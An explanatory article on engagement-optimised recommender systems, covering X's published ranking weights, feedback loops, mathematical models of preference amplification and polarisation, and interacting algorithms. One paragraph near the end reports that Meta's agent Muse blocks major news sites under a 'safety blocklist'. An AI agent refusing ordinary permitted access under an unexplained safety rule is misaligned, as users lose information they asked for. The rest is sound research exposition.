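# Engagement optimisation and attention capture by interacting recommender systems

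## How ranking systems work and how they affect one another

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Facebook's Feed, TikTok's For You page, YouTube's suggested videos and Amazon's product search each use one. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Recommender systems exist because of this scarcity.

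Attention is spread very unevenly across posts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election on X (formerly Twitter). Posts appeared on people's screens a mean of 2,108 times, but the median was 17. Follower counts, timing, luck and the platform's choice of what to show to whom presumably each account for some of that gap.

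Most large platforms rank items by how much engagement a model predicts for them, a practice called engagement optimisation. Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Platforms use it as a proxy for whether people are glad to have seen an item, which they rarely measure. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it, though some run occasional surveys. Clicks are easy to record and are close to what advertisers pay for.

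### From millions of posts to one screen

In 2023, X became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail, and it has published new versions since. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version, a repository of about 615,000 lines. Other feeds have different components but follow the same steps of selecting candidates, ranking them and assembling the page.

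Ranking begins with selecting candidates. When someone opens X's For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts from across the platform. In the 2023 version, roughly half came from accounts the user follows and half from strangers. Finding good posts by strangers is the harder job. X (2026), in the notes that accompany its code, describes two neural networks for it. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The system then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, explain that this preliminary step is needed because scoring every post for every user would take an infeasible amount of computation. Later stages cannot recover a post that this step missed.

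Engineers use engagement to judge even the stage that selects candidate videos for ranking. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that now supplies candidates on TikTok (the name is unrelated to the platform X). In A/B tests, which give a random share of users the new version, engagement with the category of video that the model serves rose by about 4.1%, while overall engagement rose by 0.011%. The gap could mean that the category is small, or that viewers moved time to it from other videos, as one would expect if attention is scarce.

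Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked authors and, on X, anything older than 48 hours. The ranking model, the part of a recommender system that scores and sorts candidate items, takes the remaining posts and estimates how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways. X's list from May 2026 has fifteen possible actions. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or lingering on a post, and four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula combines the fifteen probabilities into one score.

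X's model scores each post without looking at the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse, but near-identical posts get near-identical scores and would appear next to each other, so hand-written rules adjust the order afterwards. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that the August 2026 code reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, and multiplies the score of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. Another rule moves some posts by authors with few followers up to around fifteenth place. The post that Bekavac and Mayer traced was a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for a user who does not follow that subscriber. Under the default settings of the 2025 code, it lost a quarter of its score for coming from an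 unfollowed account and a quarter of the remainder for being a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the model's score.

Some rules serve the business more openly, such as those that insert advertisements at this point. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into people's feeds until the videos reach a certain number of views.

Once the page appears, the platform logs what the user does with it. The screen design affects what the platform can measure. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so it can record how long the user was willing to watch each video. The log becomes training data for the next version of the model, which creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. Someone who watches one kitchen-repair clip to the end, perhaps out of curiosity, gets more repair clips, watches some of them, and so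 supplies evidence of an interest in repairs. The log has no data on whether they would have watched the gardening films that the system never showed. A disturbance in the loop fades or grows depending on the loop gain, the factor by which each pass multiplies it.

### The weighted score

The formula in the middle of all this is short. Write $p_k$ for the predicted probability that this viewer takes action $k$ on this post, and $w_k$ for the weight that the platform gives to that action. The score is

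$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k .$$

The probabilities are forecasts, which a platform can check against what people later do. The weights reflect how much the platform values a like relative to a reply or a complaint, which data alone cannot determine.

In the 2025 code all thirty weights stood at a default of zero, with the real values kept elsewhere, so outsiders could see which actions X predicted and had no idea which ones it favoured. The August 2026 release filled the gap. Antipov lists these among others:

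| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by private message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not counts of past likes and reports. Readers at once misread them to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score noticeably. For a viewer with a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

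An invented example shows how much rides on the weights. Suppose a feed has room for one more post and two candidates. One is a careful article about a city budget, which this viewer would like with probability 10% and comment on with probability 1%. The other is a provocative post calling the budget a theft, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. Let a like have weight 0.5, as on X, and start with the same weight for a comment:

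| | Careful article | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Comment weight 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Comment weight 5 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.27 |

The article scores higher than the other post in the first row and much lower in the second. The order reverses when the comment weight passes 0.75, where the article's lead from likes (0.5 × 0.06) equals the other post's lead from comments (0.75 × 0.04). The ranking can favour provocation even if nobody at the platform chose that and the model has no concept of it.

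Other weights can reverse this order, so a single large weight is not enough to predict what a feed will favour. If the viewer has a 0.5% chance of tapping "not interested" on the provocative post and a 0.05% chance of doing so on the article, X's weight of −43.2 for that tap lowers the post's score to 0.054 and the article's to 0.078, which puts the article back on top.

It is also unclear whether comments indicate provocative content. Li and Gao class likes and reposts as fast reactions, and replies and quotes as slow, thoughtful ones. Among posts in their data with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for posts linking to credible ones. On those figures, a heavy reply weight would, if anything, help the credible sources. The data do not refute the example either, because a source's credibility does not determine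 how provocative its stories are. Li and Gao object instead to adding up weighted probabilities, which makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, 27 points of predicted likes added as much to a post's score as one point of predicted replies. A post that nobody will reply to can therefore still reach the top if enough people will like it.

### What platforms have ranked for

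According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it. That target can reward misleading thumbnails, because viewers click before they know what the video contains. YouTube moved to watch time in 2012 and has since described its target as "valued watchtime", which combines predicted watch time with a judgement of how much the viewer will value having watched.

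In 2016, Instagram replaced its reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) with engagement-based ranking. Facebook had already ranked its feed for years, and in January 2018 it announced that it would target "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) instead, which in practice put more weight on comments and on exchanges between people. When Twitter's first weights appeared in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen wrote that replies were the most important signal, "very similar to MSI for FB", in a post reproduced in NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*

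Advertising explains some of the differences between platforms' ranking systems. Video platforms mostly charge advertisers per view, so they are selling viewers' time. Facebook and X more commonly charge for actions such as clicking a link or buying a product, and the Knight Institute's paper connects this with feeds designed to encourage interaction.

Platforms also change their ranking targets more often than these landmark dates suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* recorded one revision of the 2023 weights soon after their publication and described frequent adjustments as normal across platforms. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced models to predict how long people look at a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes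 X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain how much weight these predictions would have relative to likes and replies. Longer reading time does not necessarily indicate deeper engagement than a like, because people also read quarrels to the end.

The larger change of 2025 and 2026 is in how the predictions are made. X's current ranker uses the architecture of Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI released openly. Instead of a sequence of words, the ranker takes in a sequence of the user's past actions (liked this, replied to that) along with the candidate post, and outputs the list of probabilities. X says it has removed every hand-made feature from the system, but this applies only to the model's inputs, and many hand-made rules still act on the scores afterwards.

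Language models also label posts for filtering. In the 2025 code, Grok can attach thirteen annotations to a post, and filters can then remove posts it has marked as spam, gore, adult or violent. The code includes the filters but doesn't define spam, so outsiders can see that Grok's labels matter but not how it assigns them. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann made a similar complaint about the newer ranker. Earlier code openly showed special treatment of Musk's posts, but a transformer has no equivalent line of code to find. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was also merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

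The weighted sum has survived all of this. X still multiplies probabilities by weights and adds them up.

### Four routes from one algorithm to another

The description so far treats the feed as a single system serving one user. In practice, it operates among other algorithms, and they affect one another in at least four ways.

Ranking systems affect one another most directly within a single platform. Lum and Lazovich map the models on a typical platform and call the result a "model spaghetti monster". Some models rank the main feed and search results or suggest accounts to follow, while others score posts for toxicity or sort them by topic. Some of these models exchange data directly. For example, the feed ranker takes a post's toxicity score from a moderation model as an input. Other connections depend on what users do, mainly whom they follow. Suppose someone searches for a bread recipe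 and the search model ranks a certain baker first. The person follows that baker, then three more that the account-suggestion model recommends, and a week later the main feed is full of posts about bread. The feed ranker didn't prompt the follows, but it used them to select posts, and the person's likes on those posts were then added to the training data.

Amplification is the extra reach an item gets from a ranking system compared with a chosen baseline, usually the reverse-chronological feed. This comparison is complicated because people choose whom to follow partly from what earlier rankings showed them. In a simulation by Lum and Lazovich with 100 otherwise identical accounts, those the system had once favoured gained extra followers, so a purely chronological feed then showed them more often too. They conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire platform. Auditors still dispute which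 baseline to use.

The second way ranking systems affect one another is through the users and creators that rival platforms share. When a teenager spends an hour on TikTok, YouTube records no activity from them for that hour, and its model trains on the remaining data. When a creator also posts a successful TikTok clip on Instagram, a video that TikTok's ranker helped make popular becomes a candidate for Instagram's ranker. Instagram also came to favour Reels, its own short-video format, in its feed. The companies' models can affect one another in this way without exchanging any data.

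Platforms can also act on the rivalry deliberately. Bekavac and Mayer found references in X's repository to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors. The references are in leftover 2023 code that the 2025 product no longer runs, and the release doesn't show how much the filters ever removed, so they are evidence of intent more than of effect.

In the third route, the people who supply content or pay for placement use their own algorithms. A creator here is anyone, human or software, who produces items that a recommender system ranks. Creators have always studied what does well, and they now use software for some of that work. cloudai-x's *x-algo-scoring* is an add-on that teaches AI assistants how X combines its predictions into a score, so someone with three drafts of a post can ask an assistant to work out which would rank highest. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*,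 Mick goes through each release of X's code with the AI model Claude and publishes advice to other users.

The platform also adapts to users who tune their posts to its ranking formula. By Mick's reading of the code, X introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and a post with the reply label is meant to lose its points for predicted replies. This is one user's interpretation of a large body of code, and Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. The same thread lists five values for the weight on "not interested" between August and about the end of November, from −43.2 to −55.72, so anyone who tuned posts to the August formula was soon using an outdated one.

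For most creators, a person still connects the two pieces of software, but sellers and advertisers have often automated that step. When a competitor's kettle moves above a shop's own in the search results, the shop's pricing program lowers its price by a few pence, and the ranker reorders the list using the new price. An advertiser's bidding program submits bids directly to the platform's auction and adjusts them according to which ones win. These algorithms exchange data directly, many times a day, although the clicks and purchases they are meant to increase still come from people.

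On the fourth route, the clicks can come from software. A user agent is an AI system that browses, compares or chooses on a user's behalf. For example, someone asks an assistant for a quiet toaster under £40. Without further human input, the assistant queries a shop, reads the list that the shop's ranker returns, opens several listings and buys one. If the shop logs those visits and the purchase as it would a person's, its model learns from them and the next human customer sees a slightly different list. Being first on the page may affect an agent's choice less than a person's, since an agent can read five hundred listings where a person reads five.

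The agent also makes its own selection. Bekavac and Mayer describe files from Meta's personal agent, Muse, dating from September 2026, that contain a list of web addresses the agent may not open. The list includes the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, and the reason the agent receives is "safety blocklist". A person who asks such an agent for the day's news gets only sources that Meta's list allows, in an order set by other companies' rankers.

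## Mathematical models of one ranking system and its users

The influence of one algorithm on another is easier to understand once the loop between a single ranking system and its users is clear. Several researchers have modelled this loop with a few equations, which show what follows from given assumptions about users but not whether those assumptions hold on TikTok or Facebook. The models differ most on whether recommendations change what people like.

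### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a platform whose operators want users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

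Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four quantities describe what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
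- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item, and this lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that the user would rather leave, but does so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each at a cost of $W$. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected welfare $S$ are therefore

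$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the second expression is negative, the user foresees a bad session and stays away, so both quantities are zero. Take $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, and let the platform try more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
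| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

Sessions double in length while welfare falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, engagement always peaks where welfare reaches zero.

If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises to 0.9 instead, the session again lasts ten items, but welfare is 10. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two cases apart.

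Engagement and welfare can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but serves them less well. Moreishness can also raise welfare, because content that appeals to impulse may be more enjoyable on reflection too. In that case, welfare first rises with $p$ and then falls. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

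The model assumes that people have fixed tastes and can forecast how a session will go. The second assumption probably makes the model too optimistic. Someone who underestimates $p$ would keep coming back for sessions that leave them worse off, so the platform would never get the warning that a sudden exit provides.

Several of the model's quantities can be measured. If surveyed users say they wanted to see five items but they saw nine, according to the log, the four extra items imply $p = 0.8$. A platform can also check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, or whether sessions get longer but fewer people visit after a change. Break reminders offer another test because they give people who have stayed only on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on.

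### Loop gain and the size of cascades

Nothing in that model accumulates from one session to the next. In a feedback loop something does. Let $x_t$ be a deviation from the usual level on pass $t$, such as the number of extra repair clips in someone's feed. The simplest loop is

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t,$$

where $g$ is the loop gain. With a gain of 0.9, ten extra clips shrink to about 3.5 after ten passes. With a gain of 1.1 they grow to about 26, and growth of this kind is runaway feedback. It cannot go on for ever, because a feed has a limited number of places, so in practice the gain falls as the feed fills up. When several algorithms share users, a deviation in one also feeds the others, and a single number no longer describes the loop.

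Sharing has a gain of its own, the branching ratio $m$, which is the average number of further shares that one share causes. One original share leads to $m$ more on average, those lead to $m^2$, and so on. After $n$ generations, counting the original, the expected total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{n-1} = \frac{1-m^n}{1-m}.$$

When $m$ is below 1, $m^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and the expected cascade size approaches $1/(1-m)$. Raising the branching ratio from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected size from 5 shares to 10, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected size only from 1.11 to 1.25. A small improvement in a post's position can therefore have a trivial effect or a very large one, depending on how shareable the post already was.

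At $m = 1$ each generation adds one expected share, so the expected total is infinite, and above 1 each generation is expected to be larger than the last. Most posts can still spread very little. Suppose the number of further shares that each share produces follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean $m = 0.9$. More than half of all cascades then stop at one or two shares, although the average is ten. Chance alone can produce some of the gap between mean and median views that Li and Gao found on X.

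The formula assumes that $m$ is constant throughout a cascade, but $m$ falls as the audience runs out, and X's 48-hour limit on posts in the For You feed removes one source of new viewers. A ranker can also raise $m$ if early shares lead it to predict more engagement and show the post more widely. Circuit breakers, rules that slow distribution once a post crosses a threshold, are meant to lower $m$.

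We can estimate $m$ from the average size of finished cascades. Every share except the first comes from an earlier one, so if the average size is 5, four shares in five came from earlier ones and $m$ is 0.8. However, it is hard to tell which earlier share caused a later one, since people also find posts through search, friends and other apps. The average also depends heavily on a few enormous cascades, so small samples can give misleading estimates.

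### Interests that keep growing

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to a person's interests. They write $\mu_t(a)$ for a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$, with positive numbers for liking and negative ones for dislike. An item can also be a whole category. The total change since the start is

$$D_t = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a)\big)^2}.$$

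The loop is weakly degenerate if $D_t$ is unbounded over time, even if it sometimes falls back to small values. It is strongly degenerate if $D_t$ tends to infinity.

In the simplest case, a user's interest $\mu_t$ in an item that the system keeps showing follows $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, where $1+k$ is the loop gain. If $k$ is positive, interest grows or falls exponentially away from the balance point $-b/k$, unless it starts exactly there.

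The main results allow for randomness. Weak degeneracy needs only a threshold above which interest has some chance of rising and below which it has some chance of falling, plus a technical continuity condition. These conditions are so weak that even an interest that always tends back to its starting value meets them if there is normally distributed noise at each step, because over infinite time the noise produces excursions of every size.

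Strong degeneracy also requires that individual steps be bounded and that the average step be upwards by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downwards by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough. Under these conditions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that reinforcement never weakens below a fixed level, since such reinforcement will push interest arbitrarily far.

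In this model, the recommender controls how fast the user's interests degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items, five of which the system showed at each step. A click raised the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and a failure to click lowered it by the same amount. A ranker with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests produced faster degeneration than two standard learning algorithms, because it kept showing the user the same favourites. Random selection produced the slowest degeneration. Every system except the random one soon narrowed to about five items.

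Exploration means sometimes showing items other than those the model predicts will do best. It slows degeneration by spreading limited showings over more items, so each interest is pushed less often. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the perfectly informed ranker, degeneration sped up, because some items shown by chance grew in appeal even faster than the old favourites. More noise slowed it again. With a fixed pool, even purely random recommendation only delays degeneration.

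A growing pool of items can prevent it. If the pool is finite and the feed never ends, at least one item must appear infinitely often. To cap how often each item is shown, the pool has to grow at least in proportion to time. With five places per step and a cap of twenty showings per item, for example, the system needs one new item every four steps.

The new items help only if the ranker shows them. In the simulations, both perfectly informed rankers showed few of them and degenerated at every rate of pool growth tested. UCB (upper confidence bound), a learning algorithm that gives priority to items it has never shown, nearly stopped degenerating even when the pool grew less than proportionally with time. Thompson sampling, which explores new items less, needed proportional growth to do the same.

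The growing pool may be less of a remedy on a real platform, because new items can closely resemble old ones, as new repair clips on TikTok do. Jiang and colleagues assume that items are independent, so watching one does not affect interest in another, and they list this as a limitation.

### When similar items reinforce one another

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption. They also object that Jiang and colleagues let every item appear infinitely often, without a recommender that chooses what to show. Their system represents the user and each item as short lists of numbers, $u$ and $x$. It scores an item as $s = u^\top x$, the sum of the products of matching entries, converts the score into a predicted probability of a like, and shows high-scoring items more often. Since similar items have similar numbers, a reaction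 to one item changes the score of every item like it.

The user's true probability of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the prediction. The gap is proportional to a sensitivity $\gamma$ and to a drift function, $r(s) = K s e^{-s^2}$, where $K$ is a constant. Drift is largest for moderate interests and fades for strong ones; the assumption is that people with firm opinions have little left to shift. The system learns from the user's reaction and makes its estimate more extreme, and the user's taste then becomes more extreme again.

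Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has one resting point, a user with no preferences, and that this point is unstable. As long as the items vary along every feature, the expected update multiplies $u$ by a matrix whose eigenvalues all exceed 1, which is the many-dimensional form of a loop gain above 1. The user's preference vector therefore gets longer at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated, every item's score moves further from zero, so likes and dislikes both intensify. Drift fades as scores grow, so the gain falls back towards 1. How fast preferences diverge remains an open question.

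In this model, unlike the earlier one, a stream of new but similar clips can cause amplification without any particular item being repeated. This weakens the case for a growing pool unless the new items are different in kind. Amplification does require $\gamma$ to be positive, because the expected update is zero when $\gamma$ is zero. If people grew bored, so that their true interest was less extreme than the prediction, the same equation would pull scores back towards zero.

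The model defines a user's true preference as the system's score plus a small drift, which is hard to accept. If the system gives someone a high score for opera, the model assumes that they love opera. In reality, the score may be wrong, and the user can correct it by not watching.

The paper also includes an experiment at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. The treatment multiplied the scores of videos containing borderline nudity by 0.1 when such videos made up more than a quarter of those a person saw in a week. Over three weeks those users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The ranker had evidently been showing them so much of it that even engagement was lower as a result. The experiment did not measure whether their taste for it had ever grown.

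### What happens when likes and shares count for more

A popularity ranking can change what people read without changing their tastes. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models people looking for news on a question with a true answer $\theta$, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Their beliefs and the news items each follow a bell curve around $\theta$. People prefer to click on items from their own side and on items near the top of the ranking. After reading an item, they may "highlight" it (like or share it) if it is close to their own view.

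A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds $1 + \eta$. The platform chooses $\eta$, and popularity determines the order that the next person sees. If $f(y)$ is the share of items with position $y$, and $\mu_H(y)$ measures how many highlights such items tend to attract, then in the long run clicks are proportional to

$$\big(1 + \eta\,\mu_H(y)\big)\, f(y).$$

When $\eta = 0$, clicks follow the supply of news, which is densest near the truth. As $\eta$ grows, more clicks go to whatever attracts highlights.

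The result depends on who does the highlighting. Germano and colleagues assume that people with extreme beliefs are more active. In the basic version of their formula, the probability of being an active highlighter is 86% for someone two standard deviations from the centre, 39% for someone one standard deviation away, and zero for someone exactly at the centre. Highlights then concentrate towards both extremes, and clicks follow. When they raised $\eta$ from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance between what people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the left and the right read rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, which gives the platform an incentive to choose a high $\eta$. They suggest taxing likes and shares to weaken that incentive.

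If people at every point of the spectrum are equally likely to highlight, the effect reverses. Most people are near the truth, so their highlights lift accurate items, and a larger $\eta$ reduces both misinformation and polarisation. This prediction can be tested topic by topic. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data on more than 10 million US users, in which shares of political news cluster at the two extremes, with no such pattern for sport or entertainment. A heavy weight on shares may therefore be harmful for political news but not for sport.

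The assumption that truth sits at the centre of opinion deserves more doubt than it has had. It makes moderates nearly right by construction and defines "misinformation" as distance from the middle. Where most people are wrong, the correct view may be at an extreme. Germano and colleagues accept that the results may change when the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides. The proofs also rely on an approximately linear relation between popularity and rank, which their simulations support.

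D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the mechanism on human participants. They first had 432 Americans choose from randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, to measure how position and political leaning affect clicks and likes. Other participants then used lists whose order depended on earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other gave likes and shares a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for left, centre and right. D'Ignazi and colleagues conclude that rewarding active engagement and personalising the ranking lead people to more extreme and more polarised news. Because the two versions differed in both weighting and personalisation, the human experiment cannot separate their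 effects. It also did not measure whether reading the articles changed people's beliefs.

To study beliefs, Germano and colleagues use surveys from around the time of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change of January 2018, which they treat as a rise in $\eta$. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely to describe themselves as outside the moderate range, relative to people who did not, from a base of 36%. In the United States, the increase among Facebook users was 7.2 points relative to users of other social media, from a base of 19%. Affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing side, rose in Italy by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's estimates, although its text gives the figure as 0.9.

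These comparisons are only suggestive, because the Italian survey did not ask about Facebook specifically and an election campaign fell within the period, though the result holds when the campaign months are excluded. The Italian shift in ideology became clear only in the third month after the change, which might explain why shorter experiments have found no effect on attitudes. Germano and colleagues kept both the mechanism and the survey finding in the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026.

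### Users who notice and hold back

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, give the user a way to resist. An opinion $x$ lies between −1 and 1. After a click it becomes a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended item $u$:

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_{k-1}.$$

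If the person does not click, the item drops out and only the two opinions count, in the same proportions.

If $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, someone strongly against a policy ($x_0 = -1$) who clicks on every one of an endless series of articles in favour ($u = 1$) ends up mildly in favour, with an opinion that settles at 0.25. It doesn't grow without limit because the loop gain here is $\beta$, which is below 1, and the original opinion keeps pulling it back towards $-1$.

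A person who clicks less and less returns to their original opinion but eventually gives up the platform. Cutting back only while their opinion has drifted beyond some tolerance keeps the final opinion within that tolerance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the person values the content relative to keeping their original opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh derive these results for a platform that always recommends the same thing, and use numerical experiments to study one that learns.

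Recovery is quick because the model assumes that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, which means that every skipped item removes at least half of the drift. In the example, three skipped articles take the person from 0.25 back to −0.92. The policies also require people to notice that their opinion has moved and then stop clicking. This takes self-control, which the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model lacks.

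### Measuring whether exposure changes taste

The models predict different results for a simple experiment. A platform adds repair clips to the feeds of randomly chosen users for a month, then stops. During and after that month, it also occasionally shows these users and a control group a repair clip in a random position, and compares how often the two groups watch these randomly placed clips.

| Model | Effect of the extra clips on taste | After the extra clips stop |
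|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues; Germano and colleagues | None | No difference between the groups |
| Jiang and colleagues | Grows without limit under reinforcement | The difference remains |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Grows, but more slowly as interest becomes strong | The difference remains unless similar items change it |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Grows up to a limit | The difference fades |

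Randomising the position matters because people click more on items near the top, so clicks logged from ordinary rankings reflect both preference and placement. A survey alongside the log would also help, because people can watch more of something even when they want less of it.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings for six months. The alternatives reduced affective polarisation, which is some evidence that changing a feed can change attitudes over months. Feelings about political opponents may respond differently from a taste for repair clips, and the result does not establish whether the effect would have lasted after the normal rankings returned. Stray and colleagues altered the feeds with a browser extension, so outside researchers could probably run a desktop version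 of the repair-clip experiment without a platform's help.

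## Mathematical models of several interacting algorithms

Two ranking systems that each settle down alone can run away together. Take an invented example in which platforms A and B share many users. Each has a loop gain of 0.6, so a burst of extra attention to an item shrinks by 40% a round. Now suppose that each platform also passes half of its extra attention to the other, because people who see a clip on A look for it on B, and creators repost on A whatever did well on B. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the extra views on the two platforms in round $t$, then

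$$a_{t+1} = 0.6\,a_t + 0.5\,b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = 0.5\,a_t + 0.6\,b_t .$$

Adding the two equations gives $a_{t+1} + b_{t+1} = 1.1\,(a_t + b_t)$. The pair has a loop gain of 1.1, and attention to the item grows by 10% a round. Starting from ten extra views on A:

| Round | Total extra views, platforms separate | Total extra views, platforms linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
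| 3 | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 25.9 |

If the cross-effect is $c$ instead of 0.5, the pair's gain is $0.6 + c$, so the pair is stable only when $c$ is below 0.4. A regulator who tested each system with the other switched off would approve both. With $c = 0.5$ and B running, A's engineers would see attention grow by 10% a round in their logs but find nothing in their own code to explain it.

When the platforms differ, with own gains $g_A$ and $g_B$ below 1 and cross-effects $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BA}$, the pair is stable if

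$$(1-g_A)(1-g_B) > c_{AB}\,c_{BA}.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.25. Only the product of the cross-effects matters, so one platform can stabilise both. If A reduces B's effect on it from 0.5 to 0.3, the right side falls to 0.15. This is just below 0.16, so the system is stable, but a disturbance would take about 54 rounds to halve. The limit on cross-effects tightens as platforms are added. With five platforms, each passing $c$ to each of the other four, the gain is $0.6 + 4c$, so $c$ must stay below 0.1 for stability.

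As with a single loop, the growth stops when people run out of attention. The cross-effects between real platforms are hard to measure because no single company holds both sets of logs.

In a real case on Amazon in 2011, described in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a seller called profnath priced a genetics textbook at 99.83% of the price set by a rival, bordeebook, which priced its own copy at 127% of profnath's. Either rule is harmless if the rival's price stays fixed. At a fixed $50, the first rule gives a price of $49.92 and the second $63.50. Together, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 on each pass, which doubled it roughly every three days. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* adds that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before profnath noticed. Neither program reacted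 to its own past prices, so the growth came entirely from their reactions to each other.

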